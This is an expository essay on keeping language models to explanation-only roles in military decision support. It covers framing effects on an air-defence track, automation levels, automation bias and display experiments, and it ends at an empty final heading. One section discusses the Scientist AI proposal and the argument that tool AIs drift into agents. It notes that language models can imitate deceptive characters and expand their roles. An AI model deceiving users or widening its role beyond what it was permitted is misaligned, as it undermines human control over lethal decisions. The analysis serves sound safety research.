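# Confining language models to explanation roles in military decision support

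## What it means for a model to explain but not decide

A decision support system is software that helps a person decide by gathering, analysing or ranking information or options. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as long decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead. Some include a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Companies advertise that these systems can write briefings, draft reports and explain a changing situation in prose.

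In an explanation-only role, a language model describes, summarises or answers questions about evidence or another system's output, but may neither recommend nor act. Some militaries, developers and researchers want to impose this limit because a model that can explain a battlefield can usually also propose what to do about it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a pilot study for the Brazilian Air Force, gives the model this kind of role. The model retrieves and explains doctrine, the force's written guidance on how to operate, and the analyst decides. By contrast, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for Brazil's armed forces in which the software estimates how severe a threat is, shows its chain of evidence and recommends a response, which a person must approve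 before it takes effect.

Wood and colleagues argue that software for processing intelligence need not displace human judgement about strikes, whereas software that nominates targets may let people offload the choice of who lives or dies. They add in a footnote that both kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes. The benefit of limiting a model to explanation therefore depends largely on how much of the decision its explanation has already settled before a person makes it.

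### From radar return to the use of force

On a warship, the path to the use of force starts with sensors. Radar picks up an object, and software joins repeated detections into a track, which is the air defence system's record of the object's position, course, speed, height and identity. The crew then work out what the object is, how dangerous it is and what they could do about it. The commander chooses a response, such as a radio call, a turn or a missile, and the crew carry it out. Researchers on automation divide this path into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Officers often know the path as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in observing and orienting, where it turns raw data into a picture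 of the situation, but also in deciding, where it can generate and rank courses of action.

The fullest general descriptions come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) sorted the advertised uses into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting anomalies, summarising news), planning and execution (choosing artillery targets, generating courses of action) and prediction (forecasting unrest, or the odds that a plan succeeds). Products rarely fit only one category, and several firms sell awareness tools that also plan or predict.

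*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a later CSET report, lists six functions instead. The software ingests data, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and interfaces with other military systems. In the report's examples of generating insights, an air defender gets a report of airborne objects that might pose a threat and of the friendly units available to intercept them, while a corps-level artillery officer gets suggestions of which units are best able to engage. The same function therefore gives the air defender information and the artillery officer advice. *Algorithms of war* (2023), a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross, is similarly broad, covering tools that display, synthesise or analyse data and "in some cases" make recommendations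 or predictions.

### An unidentified aircraft and two true explanations

Suppose a warship is patrolling a busy strait. Its radar is tracking an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, closing at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute. The commander wants to decide before the aircraft comes within 12 nautical miles, which leaves four minutes. The aircraft has not replied to the coded radio queries known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe".

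What else would the crew look at? Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), summarised a series of studies with experienced US Navy air defence personnel. The studies identified 18 cues that crews use to judge an aircraft, six of which carried the most weight. For this aircraft the six read as follows:

- Origin: an airfield that airliners and military jets share.
- IFF: no reply. Two airliners on the same route also failed to reply last week.
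- Intelligence: a report this morning warned of a possible air attack on ships in the strait.
- Altitude: 18,000 feet, descending slowly.
- Commercial air route: the aircraft is four nautical miles outside it, flying parallel to it and towards the ship.
- Radar emissions: weather radar only, of a type that airliners and some military aircraft carry.

A language model could explain the track like this:

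> The aircraft took off from an airfield that military jets use. It has not replied to identification signals. It is outside the commercial air route, descending, and closing on the ship at 420 knots. An intelligence report this morning warned of a possible air attack on ships in this strait.

Or like this:

> The aircraft took off from an airfield that airliners use. It is flying parallel to a commercial air route at a normal speed for an airliner, and it emits only weather radar. Two airliners on this route failed to reply to identification signals last week.

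Every sentence in both texts is true, so a line-by-line check would find no errors, and neither text names a course of action. Yet a commander who reads only the first has reason to prepare to fire, while one who reads only the second has reason to hold fire and keep calling. The texts differ in framing, which is the selection, order and wording of true statements. Framing can change what a reader concludes.

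The Navy findings give some reason to think the choice of text would matter. Crews began with a hypothesis about the type of aircraft and tested the cues against it. Liebhaber and Feher report no evidence that crews changed their hypothesis when data conflicted with it. Crews fitted the conflicting data to the hypothesis, and in about 36 percent of such cases they gave a reason for the mismatch. Yet a single unexpected value among the six most heavily weighted cues was likely to change their threat rating. This research did not involve language models, but it suggests that an explanation given before a crew has formed a view could supply the hypothesis, and that leaving out one cue could change the rating.

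### Explaining, recommending and deciding

Here, explaining means stating what the evidence is or why a system produced an output. Recommending means naming one or more courses of action as preferable. Deciding means committing to a course of action, and that power can be divided. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), a paper on cloud computing, distinguishes the rights to select an action, authorise it, execute it and recover from it afterwards. It puts advice at the low end of its scale, where a model influences a decision without controlling what happens next. A model confined to explanation holds none of the four rights.

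"The aircraft is descending" is clearly an explanation and "warn it again by radio" is clearly a recommendation, but ordinary decision support produces a lot of output that is harder to classify.

Liebhaber and Feher proposed a window that lists tracks from most to least threatening, so that a busy crew can take in the situation at a glance. This list does not recommend an action, as a ranking of possible responses would. But a crew without time to review every track will work from the top, so the order determines which aircraft get their attention.

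A confidence score such as "hostile, 80 percent" does not name an action, but if a ship's orders require the crew to engage anything above 75 percent, the score determines whether they engage. Whether the model explains or decides therefore depends partly on a rule outside it. Wording also matters. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. It classes the first as prediction and the second as awareness. The second is better because it shows where the number comes from, but a hurried reader may well draw the same conclusion from both. The air defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to numerical threat ratings, which they distrusted because a number implies more precision than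 the judgement has.

The definition works least well for omission. Suppose the commander could warn the aircraft again, turn the ship, send a fighter to look, ask civil air traffic control about the flight, or fire. The model describes four of these options evenly but leaves out the call to air traffic control. It has not named any option as preferable, but its omission makes the commander less likely to choose the one that might have identified the aircraft. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, offers a comparison from criminal law. A police officer gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out an alibi supported by video, and the prosecutor files charges. The prosecutor made the decision, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge.

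How well that comparison fits depends on what else the reader can see. A prosecutor who holds the whole file can find the alibi, and a crew with the raw tracks can find the missing cue, if they have time and know to look. Probasco and Toner similarly argue in their 2025 report that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly be given to a senior commander who lacks the background to notice what is missing or invented.

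The question "why is this track a threat?" assumes that the track is a threat. A model that replies with the first explanation above is accurate but also accepts that premise. To stay neutral, it would also have to give the evidence that the aircraft is harmless. Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display presented both kinds of evidence without prose. It had bars on one side for cues that raised the threat rating, bars on the other for cues that lowered it, and the raw values in between.

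### The evidence, another system's output, and the model's own reasoning

That same question can be about the aircraft, the software that rated it, or the model answering, and each requires a different check.

An explanation of the evidence ("it is descending and has not replied") can be checked against the recorded track of the aircraft. The dangers are that the explanation may get facts wrong or frame them misleadingly.

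An explanation of another system's output has to match how that system works. In Liebhaber and Feher's model of threat rating, an aircraft near a coast gains 0.2 points for a speed of 250 knots and 1.8 points for 500 knots, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone can therefore check the claim "its speed is the main reason for the rating" against the calculation. A language model that sees only the rating and the track could give a plausible reason that played no part in the calculation. When the other system is a neural network, there may be no such list of points to check against. Even an accurate explanation of a rating does not show whether the rating is right.

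The model's own reasoning is even harder to explain. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models fabricate justifications that match what users expect rather than the process that led to the output, and that these justifications can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) is about models that account for human choices. It distinguishes between predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires grounds for thinking that the account tracks what produced the choice. The same distinction applies when a crew member asks the model why its summary led with the missing IFF reply.

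### What the boundary is supposed to guarantee

"The model only explains" can mean that the model has no authority to act, that it does not influence the outcome, or that its role will stay narrow over time. Evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the others.

Authority is the simplest to establish. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their report with a March 2026 statement by the US admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An inspector can test such a claim by examining software permissions, network connections and standing orders to see whether any output can reach a weapon without a person's approval. The claim also fits the legal position the ICRC set out in a submission to the United Nations, that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must judge whether those attacks are lawful and remain accountable for that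 judgement.

A model that only explains can still influence the decision. Davidovic separates normative authority, the right and power to make morally and legally weighty choices, from epistemic authority, the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. She criticizes more active systems that task sensors and decide what data to gather, and argues that leaving the final decision to a human does not make them acceptable. An explanation-only model does less on its own, but it still selects what goes into the explanation, so it takes over some of the work of forming beliefs even though the commander makes the choice.

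A useful explanation influences decisions, so a model that provides one cannot literally have no influence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation *z* as a function of a model's prediction *ŷ* and the features *x* used to make it, *z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*), and treats its purpose as improving a person's decision. By that standard, an explanation that never changed anyone's action would have no value. Since *z* contains nothing beyond *ŷ* and *x*, an ideal reader with both and unlimited time would learn nothing from it. Explanations help real readers because their time is limited, but a commander with four minutes also has little time to check the explanation. A defender of the boundary between explaining and deciding can reasonably claim that the model moves decisions only towards what the full evidence supports.

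Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is the best-known way that confining a model to explanation can fail. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two kinds of resulting error, drawn from earlier aviation research. A commission error is following machine output that other evidence contradicts. For example, a crew reads the model's explanation and fires on an aircraft, although the crew's own displays point to an airliner. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the explanation leaves out that the aircraft is descending and nobody checks its altitude. In the paper's terms, the bias is weak when people never consult the contradicting evidence within reach, and strong when they see it and follow the machine anyway.

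Both forms of automation bias require that contrary evidence was available. If a crew can see only the model's summary and follows it into a mistake, that is not automation bias, because they had nothing to check it against. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, and a four-minute limit might count as one. So a low rate of automation bias would not by itself show that the model did not influence the crew's decisions. Better evidence comes from experiments that give comparable people the same case with and without an explanation, or with different true explanations, and compare what they decide.

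The claim that the role stays narrow means that there will be no role expansion, in which a system goes from informing to recommending or acting over time. Probasco and colleagues describe early products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to uncrewed vehicles through one conversational interface. They expect that, without clear limits, operators will use such a tool for tasks its developers did not test it on, often without noticing. On the ship, a user would only have to follow "what is this track?" with "what should we do?". Ruling out role expansion requires records from months or years of service, which neither an audit of permissions on the day of delivery nor an hour in a laboratory can provide. The records need to cover what users asked, what the model answered, and how software updates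 and orders changed what it was allowed to do.

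## Supervisory control theory and the line between informing and deciding

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before language models existed, and much of their vocabulary comes from undersea work. In the 1970s, the operator of an underwater mechanical arm could steer it directly or have a computer run a short routine. In one routine written at MIT, the arm gripped a nut, gave it a half turn and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The operator could take back the controls at any moment. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed.

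Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed such systems and described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated these ten levels in the form that later writers usually cite. The right-hand column below applies them to the unidentified aircraft approaching the warship.

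| Level | What the computer does | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | The crew think of every response and choose one |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists a radio warning, a turn, a fighter, a call to air traffic control and a missile |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists only the warning and the missile |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes another warning |
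| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It transmits the warning when the commander presses a key |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It fires in 30 seconds unless the commander stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It fires and reports the launch |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It fires and reports the launch if the commander asks |
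| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It fires and may or may not report the launch |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It fires, and the crew have no part in the matter |

The promise that a human makes the final decision is consistent with every level from 1 to 5, and arguably with level 6. A model that explains the track but never mentions a response is at level 1, the same level as a ship with no computer. The levels mainly describe how a machine chooses and carries out actions, so they barely account for a machine that supplies the information behind the choice.

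### Four functions in place of one scale

To fill that gap, Parasuraman and colleagues rated automation separately for each of four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. Automation of acquisition is modest when the machine highlights certain tracks and high when it filters out the rest, so that the operator never sees them. Simple automated analysis projects an aircraft's course a few minutes ahead, while more advanced analysis combines many variables into one value or summarises the data to suit the situation. A ship can therefore have highly automated sensing and analysis while its crew make the decisions and fire the weapons themselves.

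Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a high level of automation for information tasks, provided it is reliable, but a low level for choosing high-risk actions. They judged automation first by its effects on the operator, then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. When a machine picks the response, the operator has less reason to evaluate the information and gradually loses track of the situation. If the machine is usually right, the operator also stops checking it and gets worse at making decisions for lack of practice. These losses matter most in high-risk decisions, where the operator may be the last person able to catch an error. An operator who still has to choose must at least think about what the information means. Experiments have since tested whether people cope better with faulty information than with faulty advice.

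This reasoning assumes that the operator still does the evaluating and can see what the machine has left out. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when the machine writes prose.

### Where an explanation falls

An explanation of the track looks like analysis because it combines several cues into an account of what is happening, but it also filters out other cues. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that a display can highlight one cue and leave the others visible, whereas someone reading a short text cannot see the cues it omits.

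An explanation also affects the selection of a response, and it does so more strongly when it leaves fewer responses that seem reasonable to a reader who accepts it. "The bridge has collapsed" leaves a supply officer free to choose another route, wait, or send for engineers. "The aircraft is hostile and will be in range in three minutes" leaves a ship's commander very few options. The same model, under the same ban on recommendations, could therefore be doing analysis in a supply office and most of the selecting in a warship's operations room.

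A language model confined to explanation can fairly be compared to a human intelligence officer, who also filters and frames information without being considered in command. But a commander usually knows an officer's habits, can ask a second officer, and can hold either of them to account. Confining a model to the officer's job does not by itself give the commander any of these advantages.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) raised a more basic objection to sorting systems by level. A task force of Pentagon advisers had reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive. The studies focused on the computer rather than on its joint work with the operator. They also implied that designers could build a vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission. In practice a system performs several functions at once,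 some under close human control and others delegated, so it can be at more than one level at a time. The task force believed that programme managers had misread Sheridan's work, treating a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given time as a series of development stages.

The label "explanation-only" can lead to the same mistake, because a model's share of a decision can grow while its permissions stay the same. On one patrol, a model might summarise intelligence reports at dawn for an officer who has an hour to check them, then explain a live track that afternoon to a crew with two minutes left. The Defense Science Board proposed deciding who performs each function in each phase of a mission and for each rank of user. It also wanted designers to state the trade-offs, such as the risk that an efficient planning aid locks its users into the wrong plan. Under that approach, a navy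 might permit the dawn summary but forbid the afternoon explanation, even though both fit the "explanation-only" label.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models built on human information processing, such as the stage model, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real control rooms face. The four stages are still useful for asking what software takes over, but they are a weak basis for predicting how safe it will be.

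### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and flight decks automated because they thought people unreliable, then left people with whatever they could not automate, mainly monitoring the machine and taking over when it failed. That job is harder than the original one, because skills fade without practice and an operator needs time to build up a mental picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning acts on minimal information. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task", because if the computer makes the decisions on the grounds that human judgement is not good enough, the human has no sound basis for choosing which of them to accept.

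Bainbridge's objections to computers that advise also apply to an explanation-only role, even though the crew still choose. The kinds of advice she listed were about underlying causes, relative importance, available actions and how to carry them out, and a model that explains why a track matters gives the first two. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly and less coherently than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

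Bainbridge also speculated about how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking, since people remember best what they have processed for meaning. If they learn less from such displays, fluent explanations that help a crew with four minutes could, over months of use, leave the crew less able to manage without them.

Supporters of the boundary between informing and deciding can draw on the engineer Mica Endsley, whose 1995 theory of situation awareness separates understanding a situation from deciding what to do about it. Her three levels of awareness are perception, comprehension and projection. A crew might perceive that an aircraft is at 18,000 feet and descending, comprehend that its behaviour fits either an airliner on approach or an attacker, and project that it will be 12 nautical miles away in four minutes. A crew can understand all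 this and still choose badly, or choose well by luck. On this account, a model could improve the crew's awareness and leave the choice to them.

Awareness in Endsley's sense is knowledge that a person holds, and a correct sentence on a screen does not guarantee that the person holds it. In her best-known test, experimenters freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask operators what was happening. A crew who had read that an aircraft was "behaving like an attacker" might agree with the sentence and still be unable to give the aircraft's altitude. The model would have supplied comprehension without the perception it should rest on, and the crew would have little basis for correcting that comprehension.

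Operators do not always lose awareness when a machine makes the choice. In the laboratory control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected among the options, although performance improved only slightly. Operators who did not have to choose may have had more attention left for monitoring. Performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The awareness result complicates the claim that leaving the choice to a person keeps that person informed.

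### Counting the same evidence twice

An accurate explanation can also mislead through simple arithmetic. Suppose the crew begin with a probability of 0.2 that the aircraft is hostile. As odds, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Suppose too that the sensor evidence (the course, the descent, the silence on IFF) is three times likelier if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

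0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 0.43.

The model now explains the track, citing the same course, descent and silence. The crew have already used all of it, so the probability should stay at 0.43. An operator who treats the explanation as a second source of equal strength multiplies again:

0.75 × 3 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69.

If the crew engage at 0.6 or above, they hold fire at 0.43 and fire at 0.69. Their decision changes with no new data, although the explanation was true and recommended nothing.

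Let *H* stand for "hostile", *D* for the sensor data and *E* for the explanation. The correct multiplier for the explanation is P(*E* | *D*, *H*) ÷ P(*E* | *D*, not *H*). If the model wrote *E* from *D* alone, the same data would have produced the same text whether or not the aircraft was hostile, so the multiplier is 1. The operator used 3. Even a mistaken multiplier of 2 would have been enough, because it raises the odds from 0.75 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6.

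The example assumes that the operator has taken in the sensor data before reading the explanation. An operator who reads the explanation instead of the displays counts the evidence once and correctly arrives at 0.43, but depends on the model for all of that evidence.

It also assumes that the explanation contains nothing new to the crew. If they did not know that two airliners on this route had failed to reply last week, that is new evidence and should change their estimate. If it makes the whole set of cues only 1.5 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a non-hostile one, the odds become 0.375 and the probability 0.27, so a good explanation has moved the crew away from firing. If the model instead points out a pattern in the data that the crew had overlooked, they should revise the original factor of 3 and apply the revised figure once.

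If the crew weigh only two possible errors, engaging at a threshold of 0.6 implies that firing on a harmless aircraft is only one and a half times as bad as sparing a hostile one. A commander should demand more certainty when airliners are nearby. At a threshold of 0.9, the double counting would not change the decision about this aircraft, but it would still change the decision about some others. Counting a factor of 3 twice changes the decision whenever the correct probability lies between a third and 0.6 for a threshold of 0.6, or between 0.75 and 0.9 for a threshold of 0.9.

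Real crews follow rules of engagement and, as Liebhaber and Feher found, test cues against a hypothesis they already hold, rather than multiplying odds. The calculation therefore shows a way that explanation can change a decision, but only experiments can establish how often people make the mistake. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the crew record their estimate before reading the explanation and to mark which sentences rest on data they have already seen.

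### Whether the role would stay narrow

The most ambitious case for explaining without acting comes from outside military research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories against each other. A user could ask for the justification of every step in a summary. The proposal is meant to keep people from losing control of very capable AI, which is a different problem from a ship's crew misjudging an aircraft, but it offers the best available argument for why explanation might be a natural limit on a model's role.

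Its starting premise is that the gravest danger comes from agency, meaning goals combined with the means to pursue them. A model with no connection to a weapon cannot fire one. On the warship, though, the commander already has the goals, and the missile battery provides the means. The danger there is that someone entitled to act will believe something false, and removing agency from the software does not prevent that.

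The argument also depends on the system having no goals. Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan for building such a system, which they call Scientist AI, and they do not think ordinary language models qualify. These models learn to continue human text, so they imitate people, who have goals and sometimes deceive, and a prompt can bring out a character the developer never intended. A navy that forbids an ordinary language model to recommend anything has restricted only its output, so the safety case for Scientist AI does not apply to that model.

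Confining a model to explanation also assumes that it can describe events without steering them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a prediction can change what it predicts, as an election forecast may. They would have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world, which removes any advantage in a forecast that makes itself come true. This addresses hidden steering by the system, but not the ordinary influence of an explanation on its reader, which is what the navy wants from the system. One of their proposed uses goes further. The system would estimate the harm that another AI's planned action might cause and block the action if the risk was too high, which would give it a veto even if it had no goals of its own.

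Gwern Branwen, an independent American writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that confining AI to providing information cannot last. The economic part of the argument is that a system that acts will get better results than one that only informs, because the latter has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive.

In air defence, the strength of this premise depends on how much time is available. Against a missile that arrives in seconds, waiting for a person can be fatal, and many missile defence systems already engage without anyone approving each shot. With the aircraft 40 nautical miles out, the commander has time for a radio call, so removing the commander gains little and could lead to an airliner being shot down. Yet Bainbridge identified a pressure to automate that applies even here. An operator who merely passes on a computer's instructions is acting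 as a transducer, a device that converts one signal into another, and the computer could use a more reliable one. If crews come to act on explanations without adding anything of their own, the case for keeping them in the loop weakens.

Branwen's other premise is that agents are better at understanding. A system that chooses which data to gather, what to look up and how long to think will learn and infer more than one that passively receives its inputs. Much the same applies on the ship, where a model that can search flight schedules, query an intelligence database and request another radar sweep will explain the track better than one with a fixed feed. Wanting better explanations is therefore enough to create pressure toward agents, even if nobody wants a machine that makes decisions. Through the kind of active evidence-gathering that Davidovic criticises, the model could gain a good deal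 of control over what the crew know while the ban on recommendations stayed in force.

Branwen concludes that people who insist on tools will lose to people who use agents. Commercial AI has moved towards agents, and Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies now focus on them. Armed forces face different pressures. They answer to law and orders, and because they seldom fight an equal opponent, they can keep a less effective system in service for years. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the US military was not making full use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, and it named operators' lack of trust as one of the obstacles. This finding is evidence that armed forces do not inevitably move towards autonomy.

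The same inquiry found that troops had often learned to use unmanned systems in combat and had put them to uses the engineers never anticipated. More recently, the role of the US military's Maven software widened from labelling drone video to supporting targeting. So although tools do not inevitably become agents, the tool-to-agent argument is a sound warning about wartime, when the benefits of a faster system are most obvious and there is the least time to test it.

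### Predictability, training and the worth of an explanation

Both camps assume that explanations are useful, but Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that they are much use to the people who operate military systems. Engineers need explanations to design software and trace faults, whereas operators need to know when the system will work and when it will not, which they can learn through training without learning why.

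Wood argues that in combat, an explanation short enough to read will leave out subtle factors that shaped the output, while one that included them would take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training to understand. Even a neat explanation may be worthless. Wood cites an image classifier for which researchers produced heat maps showing which parts of a photograph counted as evidence for each label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly the same. Explanations may also do harm by persuading commanders that anyone can run the system after general training, or by becoming an ethical "check box" that replaces training.

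Wood's preferred model is the handler of a military dog, who cannot read the animal's mind but knows from long practice when it will misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, for example. He could tell a stranger that one kind is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger would not know what "usual" was.

This is a strong argument against treating explanation as a substitute for experience. The best reply builds on Wood's concession that a system can surprise even a good handler when it meets conditions outside its training. Familiarity helps a crew most with cases like those they have practised. When the case is strange, they need to know what this particular rating is based on. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial computers. She argued that an operator who disagrees with a computer must be able to trace back through its decisions to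 find where the disagreement starts, so the computer must work by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow. The crew therefore need a short chain of steps they can check, which a paragraph of fluent prose may not provide.

A dog handler works with the animal daily and soon learns whether a prediction was right. Air defence crews rarely face a real attack, and Bainbridge notes that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. Practice therefore does not fully prepare crews for rare and dangerous cases, where an explanation of the individual case would be most valuable.

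Wood was writing about explanations of what a weapon or its software does. A language model that explains the evidence is one more system whose behaviour the crew must learn to predict, including when it tends to drop a caveat or leave out a cue. His remedy applies to the model too, so crews would have to train with the particular model they will use, on exercises in which some of its explanations are incomplete or wrong. A software update could undo much of that training because the updated model might behave differently.

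## Experiments comparing information displays with recommendations

If a machine that only informs is safer than one that recommends, people should cope better with wrong information than with wrong advice. Crocoll and Coury tested this in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), using a simulated air defence task in which people had to identify aircraft. One aid gave the aircraft's status, another recommended an action, and a third did both. All three helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, performance fell more among people who received recommendations than among those who received only the status.

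The "status" in that experiment was an identity, a conclusion drawn from several cues. The experiment therefore compared a machine that interprets with one that advises, which is close to the choice a navy faces with a language model.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. Both displays improved the pilots' handling when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots using them performed worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

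Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. This supports having language models explain rather than recommend. Information can still do harm, since crews with a wrong display did worse than crews with none. Each group had nine pilots, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

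Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a military task. Their 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets in a command and control simulation. Sometimes the software only organised the information they needed, and sometimes it helped to choose the match, in one of three ways. The software was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did when the software was 80 percent reliable, and both reduced it at 60 percent.

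Information displays had an advantage over recommendations when the aid was more reliable. This fits Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's prediction that operators stop checking a machine that is usually right. The result is encouraging for well-tested systems, but less so for a language model that is reliable on common questions and poor on rare ones, because its users may not know which kind they have asked.

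### What eighteen experiments had in common

By 2014, Linda Onnasch, a psychologist in Berlin, and three colleagues had pooled 18 experiments of this type, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted an aid as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it took over a later one of the four stages, such as selecting an action instead of analysing information. They expected more automation to improve performance when it worked and worsen performance when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

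Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*),

where *C* counts the pairs of conditions in which the more automated one had the better result and *D* counts the pairs in which it had the worse. If performance drops at each step across three aids, all three pairs fall under *D* and τ is −1.

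Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but performance after the automation broke down tended to get worse (−0.34 across nine). Operators' awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although results varied and two experiments found the opposite.

The team also looked at the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They called this transition a critical boundary and suggested that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps them when the automation fails.

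The average of about −0.9 is the strongest numerical evidence in this literature for an explanation-only role, but only two of the six experiments had a breakdown score. Those scores were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both experiments. Tau also doesn't measure how much performance fell. A small drop and a disastrous one both give −1, provided each is statistically significant.

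The definition of failure matters even more here, because the breakdown score measured how people did the task by hand after the aid had stopped working altogether. A crew can see that a screen has gone blank but may not see that an explanation has left out a cue. Errors caused by trusting a misleading aid were counted in the measure of awareness, where the overall correlation was much weaker. The −0.90 correlation is therefore relevant mainly to Bainbridge's worry about operators who must suddenly take over. The individual experiments on aircraft identification, icing and targeting are better evidence about the danger that a plausible but wrong account misleads a crew.

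### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most of the pooled experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack prediction on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews followed test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the lumberjack model predicted it would fall. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure, and their workload did not change as predicted.

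This was one of several control-room studies behind Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts. Two years earlier, they gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. They also argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not tested their model. The failure was a valve that did not close, and the procedure system kept working, so there was little reason to expect the system to make crews worse at dealing with the valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. On a warship, an operator could do well on such a measure by knowing that altitude matters, without knowing that a particular aircraft is at 18,000 feet. They added that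 the experiment had only eight crews for each order of conditions and did not measure routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five criticisms and kept their conclusion. They are right that trained crews with established procedures may not behave like students, and a ship's operations room is more like a control room than a psychology laboratory. But the objection about the valve is decisive here. Because the aid never misled anyone, the experiment cannot show whether experienced crews would catch a wrong recommendation or a wrong explanation more often than students do.

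### When a fact leaves only one response

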